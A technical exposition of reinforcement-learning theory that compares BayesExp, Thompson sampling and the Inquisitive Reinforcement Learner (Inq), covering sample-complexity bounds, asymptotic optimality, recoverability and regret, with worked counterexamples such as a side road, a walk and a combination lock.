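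In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) improved the bound for finite classes with an algorithm they also called BayesExp. This version measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. The agent explores when some model's predictions differ enough from the mixture's under a policy that is optimal for the mixture or for a plausible model. It then adds each model's squared distance from the mixture to a running sum for that model, and drops the model when its sum exceeds log(4K/δ²), where K is the number of models. The true model's sum stays below this limit with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

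For values between 0 and 1, the 2014 bound is

416 · K · d · log(4K/δ²)/ε²

steps, where d is the effective horizon. With ten models, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.9 billion steps. The explicit constants for MERL give about 10^14. For ten deterministic environments, the optimistic agent of Sunehag and Hutter needs at most about 2,300.

Much of the 1.9 billion comes from the generality of the proof, and easy classes allow far better guarantees. Lattimore and Hutter consider ten bandits with ten arms each and an agent that values only the next reward. In each bandit a different arm has the highest mean. If that mean exceeds the others by 0.2, the bound is about 7,500 steps. In their hardest class, the better of two actions changes at one of K possible dates, and only one of the actions reveals whether the change has happened. The agent has to test again after each date, and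 must be nearly certain every time because the small chances of error add up.

A sample-complexity bound judges each step against what is still achievable from the agent's current position, so, like asymptotic optimality, it does not account for the lasting loss from falling into a trap. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some contrived classes an agent minimises its count of bad steps by entering a trap immediately, since every action is optimal from then on. They regard this as a failure of the criterion. MERL does not behave this way, and its bound is worse as a result.

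Both algorithms also take ε and δ as fixed inputs. They may stay up to ε below the optimum forever, and with probability up to δ they may do worse. They are therefore not asymptotically optimal, even in the finite classes where their guarantees hold.

### Acting on a model drawn at random

Thompson proposed a different way to explore bandits in 1933. The agent draws a model at random according to its posterior and acts as if that model were true. For Markov decision processes, Strens suggested in 2000 that the agent should keep to the drawn model for about as long as it needs to plan ahead. Leike and colleagues adopted this for general environments in 2016. Their agent repeats two steps:

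1. Draw a model ρ from the posterior.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for H_t(ε_t) steps, where ε_t falls to zero.

Each such stretch is a block. In the example with a 1 per cent chance that arm B gives a reward of 1, the agent draws the model in which it does in one block out of a hundred, on average, until it has tried B. If B gives a reward of 0, the agent still pulls it for the rest of the block, which lasts 44 steps with γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 0.01, and then never draws that model again.

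The Thompson sampling agent explores only in ways that would be optimal if some plausible model were true. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues count this as an advantage over BayesExp, which also investigates parts of the environment it already knows to be poor in reward. However, Thompson sampling ignores actions that are informative but never optimal. If a button gives no reward but reveals which of 100 arms is best, BayesExp presses it and Thompson sampling never does.

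Leike and colleagues give an example in which Thompson sampling loses a lot of reward while exploring. One arm always gives a reward of 1 − c, where c is small. Of n other arms, one always gives 1 and the rest give 0. With n = 100, c = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent takes the safe arm forever and loses 0.001 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 50 wrong arms before it finds the best one. It stays with each arm for a block of 44 steps, so it loses about 2,200 in reward. The Bayesian agent's total loss exceeds this only after about 2.2 million steps.

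### Why the drawn policy is nearly optimal

Leike and colleagues state that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class of environments, for any discount function. Their proof starts from two facts: the posterior weights converge with probability 1, and the weight of the true environment μ does not go to zero. From some step on, a finite set of models has nearly all the weight, and each model in the set keeps at least a minimum weight, such as 0.1.

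By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the surviving models' predictions of what will happen under the agent's own policy also converge to those of μ. In each block, the agent draws each surviving model with probability at least 0.1 and follows that model's optimal policy, so it follows any given one of these policies for two consecutive blocks with probability at least 0.01. If the predictions of μ and another surviving model for one of these policies over two blocks differed by D, their predictions for the agent's own policy would differ by at least 0.01·D. This difference vanishes, so D must vanish too.

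Now let ρ be the model the agent draws, and write V_μ(π) for the value of π in μ. Once the surviving models agree about each other's optimal policies to within η,

V_μ(optimal policy for μ)
≤ V_ρ(optimal policy for μ) + η
≤ V_ρ(optimal policy for ρ) + η
≤ V_μ(optimal policy for ρ) + 2η.

The middle inequality holds because no policy does better in ρ than ρ's optimal policy. The drawn policy is therefore within 2η of the optimum in the true environment, μ. The agent only needs to draw a model whose best policy also does well in μ, so it does not need to identify μ. The probability of drawing a model outside the surviving set goes to zero, and so does the expected gap from the optimum.

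### A difficulty late in the block

This argument holds for the steps at which the agent draws a model. Leike and colleagues extend it to every step of the block by assuming that the agent could still be following the policy of any surviving model. This assumption fails once the agent's actions have revealed which model it drew. A gap at the end of a block has little weight at the start, because only about a fraction ε_t of the discount weight remains by then. A policy can therefore be nearly optimal when the agent draws it and poor one horizon later.

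A class of two environments, which is not in their paper, shows that the theorem fails as stated. Let γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 1/t⁴, and let each environment have a prior weight of 1/2. In the true environment μ, a main road gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. From step 1,000 on, the agent can enter a side road at the start of each block. The side road gives a reward of 1/2 at each step in the first half of the block and 1/4 at each step in the second, and the agent can return to the main road at any time.

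The other environment, ρ, differs from μ in two ways. Entering the side road at step t pays 1 instead of 1/2 with probability 10/t², and an attempt to turn back pays 0 until the block ends. At step 1,000 a block lasts 263 steps, so its second half holds less than a millionth of the remaining discount weight. The lower pay there costs less than 0.00000025 in value, while the chance of a bonus is worth 0.0000005. The optimal policy for ρ therefore enters the side road and stays on it. In μ, staying on the main road is optimal. (A tiny toll on the side road would make it the only optimal choice.)

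Suppose μ is the true environment. The agent never receives the bonus, but even under ρ the chances of receiving one add up to less than 0.0001 over all blocks, so its absence is hardly any evidence against ρ. Neither optimal policy tries to turn back. The agent therefore keeps drawing ρ in about half of all blocks, and in the second half of each of these it earns 1/4 when it could turn back and earn 1/2. The expected gap returns to about 1/8 in every block, and the average gap and the reward lost per step both stay near 1/16.

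If ε_t falls more slowly, the same construction still prevents convergence in mean, provided the side road opens only in blocks far enough apart. In a larger class, other models might lead the agent to test the way back, so the example does not settle the case of all computable environments. Deterministic environments avoid the difficulty because models that still fit the observations cannot differ by tiny probabilities, and if they disagree about the next two blocks, new observations will soon rule some of them out.

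### Two exploratory actions in a row

The gap along an individual history can persist even when the expected gap vanishes. Leike and colleagues show this with geometric discounting and a class of deterministic environments ν_∞, ν_1, ν_2, .... In ν_∞, action β gives a reward of 1/2 in the starting state. Action α gives no reward and leads to a second state, where β also gives no reward and returns the agent to the starting state. Choosing α again instead delays the return by one step. The environment ν_k is the same until step k, after which taking α twice in a row makes a higher reward reachable.

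Suppose the true environment is ν_∞. A failed test at step s rules out only the ν_k with k ≤ s. As more steps pass, the path will have opened in some of the remaining ν_k, and each of these keeps at least its prior weight until the next test. The agent therefore eventually draws one of them and tests the path again, so with probability 1 it tests the path infinitely often.

After the first α, the best the agent can do is return at once. This gives it one reward of 0 and then 1/2 at every step, for a value of γ/2. But the agent is still following the drawn model, whose policy requires a second α, so it receives 0 at least twice and its value is at most γ²/2. The gap is at least

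γ/2 − γ²/2 = (γ − γ²)/2,

which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9. It returns to this level at every test, so Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, for the same reason as the earlier agent that makes its mistakes in pairs.

The expected gap still goes to zero because the tests become rare. With a prior weight of 1/2 on ν_∞ and 1/(2k(k + 1)) on each ν_k, the probability of drawing an untested model after a test at step s is at most 1/(s + 2). After a test at step 1,000, the agent makes about a thousand draws, on average, before it tests the path again.

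Leike and colleagues expected that drawing a new model at every step would give strong optimality under strong assumptions about the discount function. It would do so in this class, because after the first α the agent would probably draw ν_∞ and turn back, so the gap would shrink over time. Completed tests would still recur, because only a completed test lowers the probability of the next attempt. A different agent, Inq, later achieved strong optimality in general environments with a bounded horizon.

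### Convergence in mean and on average

Neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other, as the earlier bandit policies with long random blocks and with pulls at the powers of two show. Thompson sampling and BayesExp can differ in the same way.

In the 2011 environments with weights 1/(k(k + 1)), a hidden reward may appear after a run of *downs* as long as the agent's past. Suppose there is no hidden reward. The probability that the agent draws a model with a hidden reward goes to zero, and so does the expected gap. But the agent draws such models infinitely often, and after drawing one at step t it plays *down* for at least t steps. Each time, the average gap rises above 1/64 again. In this class, Thompson sampling is therefore optimal in mean but not weakly optimal.

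Conversely, in the class of all deterministic computable environments, BayesExp can be weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. Its policy is deterministic, so optimality in mean would amount to strong optimality in this class, which the 2011 theorem rules out.

Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and Cohen and colleagues' *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) nevertheless list weak optimality as a property of Thompson sampling, without conditions. The unconditional claim is false, because weak optimality fails in the 2011 environments, where the horizon grows in proportion to time, and on the side road, where the horizon is constant but ε_t falls quickly. Neither example rules out weak optimality under geometric discounting when ε_t falls very slowly, for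 instance like 1/log t.

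## When asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret, 2016

A vanishing value gap does not by itself limit regret, because the gap ignores past losses and discounts future rewards. In their paper on Thompson sampling, Leike and colleagues gave conditions under which these differences stop mattering. Suppose a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in an environment μ. Its regret in μ is then sublinear if μ is recoverable and the discount function meets three conditions:

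- every weight γ_t is positive;
- the weights never increase from one step to the next;
- for every ε > 0, the effective horizon H_t(ε) grows more slowly than t.

The theorem applies to any policy in a single environment μ, regardless of how the policy learns. It is nontrivial even for a policy that knows μ and always maximises discounted value, because such a policy can still have large regret.

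### Recoverability

An environment μ is recoverable if

sup over π of | E_π*[V*_μ(h)] − E_π[V*_μ(h)] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where h is the history before step t and π* is the policy with the highest discounted value in μ. Both terms give the best value still attainable at step t. In the left-hand term π* has acted up to then, and in the right-hand term some other policy has, possibly the worst one. If the difference vanishes, an agent can behave as badly as possible for t − 1 steps, switch to the optimal policy, and lose almost nothing in value from then on. Heaven and hell fails this test, because the two terms stay at 1 and 0.

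Recoverability depends on the discount function as well as on the environment. In a corridor where only the last room gives reward, at 1 per step, a bad policy might leave the agent seven unrewarded steps away from that room. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, the best attainable value is then 0.9^7, or about 0.48, instead of 1. This is true at step 10 and at step 10 million, so the corridor is not recoverable. Under the weights exp(−√t)/√t, the same seven steps account for about 3.4 per cent of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.35 per cent at step 1,000,000. The delay matters less over time because these weights make the agent look further ahead.

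Leike and colleagues point out that, with a fixed horizon, an environment is recoverable only if it allows faster and faster recovery as time passes. Ordinary communicating decision processes don't, so they are generally not recoverable under geometric discounting. Bandits are an exception, because their best attainable value never depends on what the agent has done. If the horizon grows without bound, every weakly communicating process with finitely many states is recoverable. (In such a process, the agent can travel between all states except any that every policy eventually leaves for good.) Leike and colleagues state this without proof, and they include processes whose state the agent cannot observe directly.

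Because the definition uses an absolute value, it also excludes environments where some other policy ends up in a *better* position than the discounted optimum. The earlier example with a steady and a delayed plan is such an environment. Halfway through a round, an agent on the delayed plan is about to receive 1, compared with 0.4 for an agent on the steady plan.

### From a small gap to a small loss

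Fix a number of steps m and let π_m be a policy that collects the highest expected total reward in those m steps. Let

d_k = E_π_m[r_k] − E_π[r_k]

be its expected advantage over the agent's policy π at step k, which may be negative. The regret of π is d_1 + … + d_m. The proof shows that the discounted average of these differences becomes small, and then that their plain sum must be small too.

Choose any ε > 0. From some step t_0 on,

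E_π_m[value of π_m]
≤ E_π_m[V*_μ]
≤ E_π[V*_μ] + ε/2
≤ E_π[value of π] + ε.

The first inequality holds because no policy's value exceeds the optimal value. The second uses recoverability, which says that the best attainable value is nearly the same after π_m as after π*, and nearly the same after π* as after π. The third follows from optimality in mean. Recoverability holds uniformly over all policies, so t_0 does not depend on m. The proof needs this because π_m can change completely when m changes.

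The expected value of a policy at step t, averaged over the histories it produces, is just the discounted average of its expected rewards from t onwards. So the chain of inequalities says that

D_t = (1/Γ_t) · (γ_t d_t + γ_{t+1} d_{t+1} + …) ≤ ε for every t ≥ t_0.

What remains is a fact about sequences of numbers, which Leike and colleagues adapted from Hutter's 2006 work on average and discounted reward. It is easiest to see with geometric weights. There D_t = (1 − γ)·d_t + γ·D_{t+1}, and solving for d_t gives

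d_t = D_t + (γ/(1 − γ)) · (D_t − D_{t+1}).

When we add this up from t_0 to m, the differences on the right cancel except at the two ends:

d_{t_0} + … + d_m = D_{t_0} + … + D_m + (γ/(1 − γ)) · (D_{t_0} − D_{m+1}).

Each D_t in the sum is at most ε, and the last term is at most (1 + ε)·γ/(1 − γ), which is about 9 for γ = 0.9. If ε is 0.01 and t_0 is 10,000, the regret after a million steps is at most 10,000 from before t_0, plus 9,900 from after it and about 9 from the last term, which together are about 2 per cent of the steps taken.

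For other discount functions the sum becomes

d_{t_0} + … + d_m = b_{t_0} D_{t_0} + … + b_m D_m − (Γ_{m+1}/γ_m) · D_{m+1},

where b_t = Γ_t · (1/γ_t − 1/γ_{t−1}) for t > t_0, and b_{t_0} = Γ_{t_0}/γ_{t_0}. The formula divides by the weights, so they must be positive. Because the weights never increase, no b_t is negative, and an upper limit on D_t carries over to b_t D_t. The b_t add up to m − t_0 + 1 plus the ratio Γ_{m+1}/γ_m. That ratio is at most H_m(ε)/(1 − ε), because the next H_m(ε) steps hold at least a share 1 − ε of the remaining weight and none of them weighs more than γ_m. Altogether,

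R_m ≤ t_0 + ε · (m − t_0 + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · H_m(ε).

If the horizon grows more slowly than m, the regret per step is at most ε in the limit. Since ε was arbitrary, the regret is sublinear. With the weights exp(−√t)/√t and the same ε and t_0 as before, the horizon at step 1,000,000 is about 9,200 steps and the regret bound is about 29,300.

The bound has the form of a rate, but nobody can evaluate it in advance because t_0 depends on the environment and on how fast the agent learns there.

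Leike and colleagues conclude that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. This conclusion relies on their proof of optimality in mean, so it has the same difficulty. In the side-road example, the true environment is recoverable because the agent can return to the main road at any moment without penalty, yet Thompson sampling keeps losing about 1/16 per step. The example does not contradict the theorem about regret, because the theorem assumes optimality in mean, which the agent lacks there. The conclusion about Thompson sampling still holds for deterministic environments, where the difficulty does not arise.

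With a small change that the paper does not mention, the argument also covers weak optimality. Under geometric discounting, every D_t in the sum except the one at t_0 has the same weight, so only their average needs to go to zero. If the running average of the value gap goes to zero with probability 1, then so does the average of the expected gaps. The 2011 agent that explores in bursts therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable deterministic computable environment.

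### Dropping the discount conditions

Leike and colleagues briefly describe how the theorem can fail without its discount conditions. An example is a bandit with one arm that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0, which is recoverable under any discount function.

Suppose even steps have weight zero. An agent that pulls the bad arm at every even step and the good arm at every odd step has a value gap of zero throughout, and its regret is m/2.

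Positive weights are not enough for asymptotic optimality to imply sublinear regret if the weights go up and down. Let the weight be 0.9^t at odd steps and 0.9^t/t at even steps. The same agent now has a gap of roughly 1/t, which vanishes, but its regret is still m/2. The gap vanishes because the current reward at every even step counts for little compared with the next one.

The condition on the horizon, however, is stricter than necessary. Leike and colleagues argue that if the horizon grows in proportion to time, a policy might spend a constant fraction of its current horizon exploring infinitely often, and so keep losing a constant fraction of the available reward. They give no example, and such a policy would not be optimal in mean. If the probability that it pulls the bad arm for a fixed share of its horizon does not vanish, the expected gap between its value and the optimal value does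 not vanish either. The effect on regret per step vanishes if that probability does.

The theorem also holds for the weights 1/(t(t+1)), but the proof needs a change. Under these weights, the ratio in the end term (Γ_{m+1}/γ_m)·D_{m+1} equals m, and D_{m+1} could be as low as −1 if π_m ruins its future to collect more reward by step m. What π_m does after step m doesn't affect regret, so we can let it switch to the optimal policy then. By recoverability, D_{m+1} is then at least −ε for large m, so the end term is at most εm and the whole bound is about 3εm.

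The implication fails for horizons that grow faster still. With weights of about 1/(t·ln² t), the remaining weight is about 1/ln t, and the agent has to look ahead to about step t² to cover half of it. Suppose the agent pulls the bad arm from step 2^(n²) until step 2^(n²+1), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the good arm at all other steps. The stretch for n = 4 runs from step 65,536 to step 131,071. At its start the gap is only about 0.11, because most of the weight lies beyond the stretch, and at the start of later stretches the gap approaches zero. But each stretch is as long as all the time before it, so by its end the agent has spent at least half of its steps on the bad arm.

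### Why the converse fails

Sublinear regret does not imply that the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value vanishes. Leike and colleagues show this with the powers-of-two bandit under geometric discounting, where each bad pull widens the gap again.

Under the weights exp(−√t)/√t, those single pulls no longer prevent asymptotic optimality. Sublinear regret still does not guarantee it, because the agent could pull the bad arm for about √t steps in a row whenever t is a power of two. These runs add about 2,470 to the regret over the first million steps, and the average regret per step keeps falling. But each run covers about 39 per cent of the weight remaining when it begins, so the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value does not converge to zero.

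Hutter proved in 2006 that if the horizon grows linearly or more slowly, convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average reward. If the horizon grows linearly or faster, the converse holds. The results below apply these theorems to the expected rewards of a policy in a bandit.

| Weights | Horizon grows like | Optimal in mean implies sublinear regret | Sublinear regret implies optimal in mean |
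|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^t | constant | yes | no |
| exp(−√t)/√t | √t | yes | no |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | t | yes | yes |
| 1/(t·ln² t) | t² | no | yes |

The two standards therefore agree in only one case in the table, where the agent looks ahead about as many time steps as it has already taken.

Sublinear regret does not imply weak optimality. The earlier policy that sometimes plays the bad arm until the next power of two has sublinear regret but is not weakly optimal. Leike notes that the powers-of-two bandit does not settle this question.

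### An optimal policy that never moves

Without recoverability, even the informed optimal policy can have linear regret. In an example that is not from the paper, an agent starts at home, where staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another place gives a reward of 1 per step, but the trip there takes seven steps without reward, as does the trip back. This is an ordinary communicating process with a diameter of 7.

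With γ = 0.9, leaving home is worth 0.9^7, about 0.48, and staying is worth 0.5, so the discounted-optimal policy is to stay forever. After 1,000 steps the agent has collected a reward of 500, while an agent that left immediately has collected 993. The regret is 493 and grows by 0.5 with each further step, even though the agent knows everything about its environment and its value gap is zero at every step.

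The environment is not recoverable under this discounting, because an agent at the distant place can get a value of 1 while the optimal agent at home can only get 0.5. A discount factor of 0.91 would make the agent leave, but under any fixed factor the agent stays home if the walk is long enough. With a factor of 0.99, a walk of 69 steps is too long.

If the weights are exp(−√t)/√t, then from step 23 on, leaving at once is better than staying forever, but for a while leaving later is better still. Waiting one more step gains 0.5 now and loses a reward of 1 seven steps from now, so it is worthwhile as long as γ_{t+7} is less than half of γ_t. This stops being true at step 32, when the agent leaves. Its regret reaches 15.5 at the end of the seven steps without reward and stays there.

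(Recoverability is sufficient but not necessary. If home pays 0.4 instead of 0.5, the agent with γ = 0.9 leaves immediately and has no regret, although the definition still fails.)

So a fixed horizon makes the theorem almost useless for decision processes with several states, and a growing horizon brings them within its scope.

### Small regret in each environment, large regret over the class

The growing horizon works for each walk length separately. With a walk of 100 steps, the agent leaves home at about step 5,300 and its regret stops growing near 2,650. With a walk of 2,000 steps, it is still at home after a million steps, with a regret of 498,000. If the class contains a walk of every length, the informed optimal policy has sublinear regret in each environment, but its worst-case regret is linear.

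Here the agent does badly because it is short-sighted, and a policy that ignored discounting would walk. In other classes, no policy can do well. One example, again not from the paper, is a lock with two buttons, 0 and 1. Every step gives a reward of 0 until the agent's latest presses match the lock's code, a string of n bits. From that press on, every step gives a reward of 1, whatever the agent does. The class contains one lock for every finite code.

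An agent can type every string in order of length, starting with 0, 1, 00 and 01. It then opens a lock with an n-bit code within (n − 1)·2^(n+1) + 2 steps, which is 18,434 steps for a ten-bit code. In each environment, its value gap is zero once the lock is open, and its regret stops growing. Each lock is also recoverable under a growing horizon, because an agent that knows the code can open it at any time with n presses.

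Now fix the number of steps m and let n be log₂ m + 2, rounded up. There are then at least 4m codes of length n. In m steps an agent can type at most m different strings of that length, because each press completes at most one. Until the lock opens, every reward is 0, so nothing the agent sees depends on the code, apart from the fact that its attempts so far have failed. If we draw the code at random, the agent therefore opens the lock within m steps with a probability of at most 1/4, and it collects at most m/4 on average. An informed agent collects m − n + 1. The average regret over these codes is at least

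3m/4 − n + 1,

and at least one code costs the agent that much. For a million steps, a code of 22 bits is enough to cost any policy about 760,000.

Every mistake in this class is reversible, unlike in the heaven and hell environments. A patient agent eventually opens every lock, but for any m, the class contains locks that no learner can reliably open within m steps, so every policy has linear worst-case regret. An agent can therefore have sublinear regret in each recoverable environment even though its worst-case regret over the class grows linearly, the fastest rate possible.

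### Rates over a list of models

To get a rate they can compute, researchers have had to restrict the problem further. In *Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues (2013) give the agent a list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … of ways to summarise its history. Each φ_j maps every history to one of finitely many states. The environment may depend on the whole history, but at least one summary, unknown to the agent, must turn it into a weakly communicating Markov decision process. The agent's regret against such a φ_j is the reward it loses compared with the best long-run average in the resulting process.

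Their algorithm, IBLB, works in episodes that double in length. In episode k it considers the first k² summaries. It first explores by running UCRL2 on each summary for an equal number of steps. Then it subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each summary's record and follows the summary with the best result. It temporarily drops that summary if the rewards fall short of what a correct summary would have delivered.

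With high probability the regret against φ_j after T steps is of order

D_j · S_j · √A · T^(2/3), up to logarithms, plus 2^⌊√j⌋,

where S_j and D_j are the number of states and the diameter under φ_j, and A is the number of actions. The exponent 2/3 reflects the division into two phases. After n steps of exploration, the agent knows the average reward of a policy to within about 1/√n. If it then relies on this knowledge for T steps, it can lose about T/√n, and the two costs balance when n is about T^(2/3).

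The term 2^⌊√j⌋ accounts for the time before φ_j enters the competition. It is about 1,000 for the hundredth summary, a million for the four-hundredth and 2^100 for the ten-thousandth. So the bound has an explicit rate for each summary but is not uniform over the list. The lock example shows why a list like this cannot have a useful uniform bound. Suppose the lock has a third button that closes it again, which makes the process communicating, and the list contains one summary for each code, in order of code length. A 22-bit code then comes after more than four million others, and the extra term exceeds 2^2,000.

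The algorithm can also draw summaries at random, favouring those with short descriptions. A simple correct summary is then likely to come up early, but one with a long description can still take exponentially long to appear.

For a finite list of summaries, Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) reduced the rate to √T in *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning*. This is the best possible growth in T, even for a single decision process. Their bound also grows with the square root of the number of summaries, which they conjecture is optimal. They left infinite lists to later work.

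### Competing only with policies that an agent can evaluate

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, drop the requirement that the environment be a decision process under some summary. They restrict the competitors instead. Let λ_π be the long-run average reward of a policy π. Its reward averaging time is the smallest τ such that, from every history h and for every number of steps T,

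| expected average reward of π over T steps from h − λ_π | ≤ τ/T.

In other words, wherever π starts, its total reward over T steps is within τ of T·λ_π. In the walk example, the policy of going to the distant place and staying there has average reward 1 and averaging time 7.

This condition partly serves the same purpose as recoverability, but it applies to the competitor. A policy with a finite averaging time must earn its usual average even after another policy has acted badly for a long time. In the heaven-and-hell environment, no policy meets the condition, because the same policy earns 1 per step from one history and 0 from another. The bound still holds there, but it gives no guarantee.

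The agent keeps one of S states in memory, which it updates by a fixed rule, and learns the value of each action in each state by an optimistic form of Q-learning. Its regret against all policies with averaging time at most τ is at most

(120·√(SA·log(2T²)) + 5τ) · T^(4/5) + 3Δ_τ·T + (54SA + 18·log T) · T^(1/5) + 2τ^5.

Here Δ_τ is the distortion, or how much the optimal value of an action can differ between histories that the agent stores as the same state, for planning horizons of τ or more. If the distortion is zero, regret is sublinear and the bound holds at the same T in every environment with the given S and A. If it is positive, the agent may lose up to 3Δ_τ per step forever. In the lock environment, an agent that remembers its last 22 presses has enough information to represent any 22-bit code, but it needs more than four million states, and the bound at a million steps is far above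 a million.

Like an agent with the weights exp(−√t)/√t, this one plans further ahead over time. Its horizon grows like t^(1/5), reaching the seven steps of the walk after about 20,000 time steps and 100 steps after about 10 billion. But here the growing horizon is only a computational device. Dong and colleagues judge the agent by undiscounted reward, so they can choose the horizon's growth rate to suit the learning problem.

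They tested the idea on a simulated service station. Each customer pays $1, and fast service costs $0.50 per step while slow service is free. The chance that a new customer arrives depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. The best policy always serves fast and earns $0.50 per step. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present, so it cannot represent the station's reputation. On average over 200 simulations, the agent still learned that fast service earns more. Two simpler agents never moved away from slow service. One assumed a fixed arrival rate, and the other tested whether a slightly higher share of fast service would help, which it does not.

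That result came from a hand-tuned schedule for the agent's optimism and memory. The agent also improved under the schedule covered by the proof, but only after a very long time. The bound is too loose to predict either outcome. Even with two states, two actions and no distortion, it falls below the trivial limit T only after more than 10^16 steps.

Dong and colleagues suspect that T^(4/5) is not the best possible rate. A modified version of the agent that knows T in advance achieves T^(2/3). They conjecture that in some environments any agent needs about τ³ steps to plan well over a horizon of τ. If so, no agent could do better than T^(2/3) without knowing T in advance.

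## Stochastic policies that converge fully, 2019 to 2026

The 2011 theorem against strong asymptotic optimality applies only to deterministic policies. When Leike and colleagues published their work on Thompson sampling in 2016, nobody knew whether a stochastic policy could achieve it. Their agent could not, because it follows each drawn policy for a whole block and so keeps reaching points where its next mistake is certain. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues showed that a stochastic policy can, if the agent has a bounded effective horizon. The value gap of their agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones.

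Cohen and colleagues point out that simpler methods, such as occasionally acting at random, are enough for asymptotic optimality in Markov decision processes. They designed Inq for environments that keep entering new states. One of their examples is a chatbot, because a person in a conversation never returns to the same state.

### Expeditions that the agent can abandon

Inq keeps a posterior over environments and usually takes the action AIXI would take. When it explores, it follows an expedition, which is a plan for m steps that names an action for everything the agent might observe on the way. For each length m = 1, 2, 3, …, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain, G_m. (BayesExp compares the same kind of quantity with its threshold.) At each step, Inq follows this expedition with probability

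min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η·G_m },

where η is a positive constant. The agent is therefore more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and the first term limits how often it follows long expeditions.

Inq also considers the best m-step expeditions that began at each of the previous m − 1 steps, and each expedition keeps the probability it had at its start. Since there are m possible starting points, all expeditions of length m have a combined probability of at most 1/(m(m+1)). These limits (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1.

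In the earlier pair of bandits, where BayesExp waits until step 319 to try arm B, one pull of that arm has an expected information gain of 0.056 nats. With η = 1, Inq pulls it with probability at least 5.6 per cent at every step, so it learns which bandit it faces within about 18 steps on average.

Inq never commits itself to an expedition. If it had to finish every expedition, its value would drop sharply whenever it began a long one. To complete a three-step expedition, Inq has to choose it three times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/36. Unless other choices happen to lead to the same actions, the probability of completing it is at most 1 in 46,656.

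In the environments where Thompson sampling fails, a test takes two exploratory actions in a row. Inq chooses again after the first action, and late in its life it will very probably not take the second, so the possible second mistake hardly lowers its value.

### Why the gap closes

The proof relies on the agent having only a finite amount to learn. The usual prior weights 2^(−K(ν)) do not ensure this, so Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some ε > 0, which give the prior finite entropy. Their argument also works for other countable classes whose prior has finite entropy and gives the true environment μ positive weight.

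Now let ρ be the probability of following the best m-step expedition at some step. Inq completes the expedition with a probability of at least ρ^m, and its expected information gain is then at least ρ/η. Each step therefore contributes at least ρ^(m+1)/η to the information that the agent expects to gain over the next m steps. Summing over all steps, and allowing for the overlap between successive expeditions, gives

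expected sum of ρ^(m+1) in μ ≤ m·η·(entropy of the prior)/w_μ,

where w_μ is the prior weight of μ. The sum is finite with probability 1, so ρ goes to zero for every m.

The total probability of exploring, β, also goes to zero. Expeditions longer than M steps contribute at most 1/(M+1) to β, which is small if M is large. There are only finitely many kinds of shorter expedition, and the probability of each goes to zero.

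Since ρ goes to zero for each length m, so does G_m, the gain from the most informative m-step plan, and therefore so does the gain from every other m-step plan. The posterior weight of μ stays above some positive number, so the mixture's predictions for every m-step plan converge to those of μ, even for plans that Inq hardly ever follows. AIXI's predictions for such plans can remain wrong forever.

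The final part of the argument fixes m so that rewards more than m steps ahead carry at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Because the horizon is bounded, the same m works at every step. Once the mixture predicts every m-step plan almost correctly, the plan with the highest value under the mixture is also nearly optimal in μ. Inq follows that plan for m steps with probability at least about (1 − β)^m, which goes to 1, so its value gap closes.

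(At this point Cohen and colleagues treat β as small on every possible continuation of the history, although their lemma covers only the history that actually occurs. The proof survives, because if β goes to zero with probability 1, the chance that it becomes large again within the next m steps also goes to zero.)

The inequality also limits how many steps can have a high exploration probability, but not when they occur. With ten equally likely models and η = 1, the one-step probability exceeds 0.01 on an average of at most 230,000 steps. For two-step expeditions the limit is 46 million steps, and it grows very quickly with m.

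The total exploration probability β can also fall much more slowly than the information gain. If η = 1 and the best expedition of every length has the same gain, a gain of 0.001 makes β about 14.5 per cent, and a gain of 0.000001 still makes it about 1.5 per cent. Exploration can lower the agent's value by up to β/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, β must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01. In this example, that requires a gain of at most about 3·10^(−13).

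### Computability, regret and a test in grid worlds

Inq is not computable for the class of all computable environments, and neither is any other strongly optimal policy. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for deterministic policies, and Cohen and colleagues note that a simple change extends the proof to stochastic ones. One such change is to use the environment described earlier, which rewards only an action the agent is unlikely to choose. Inq is computable for smaller classes, such as finite ones.

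Cohen and colleagues give no regret bound, though they would like one for ergodic decision processes. The 2016 regret theorem partly substitutes for one. Strong optimality implies optimality in mean, so under geometric discounting Inq has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class, including bandits. The theorem does not give a rate.

They also tested an approximate version in simulated grid worlds of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. One cell in each world contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered. They compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling over 50 simulations, with γ = 0.99 and η = 1. All three did about equally well in the smaller worlds. In the larger ones, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling.

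This is probably because all agents planned only six steps ahead. When the Thompson sampling agent drew a model in which the dispenser was further away, all plans seemed equally good, so it moved at random. Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit new cells.

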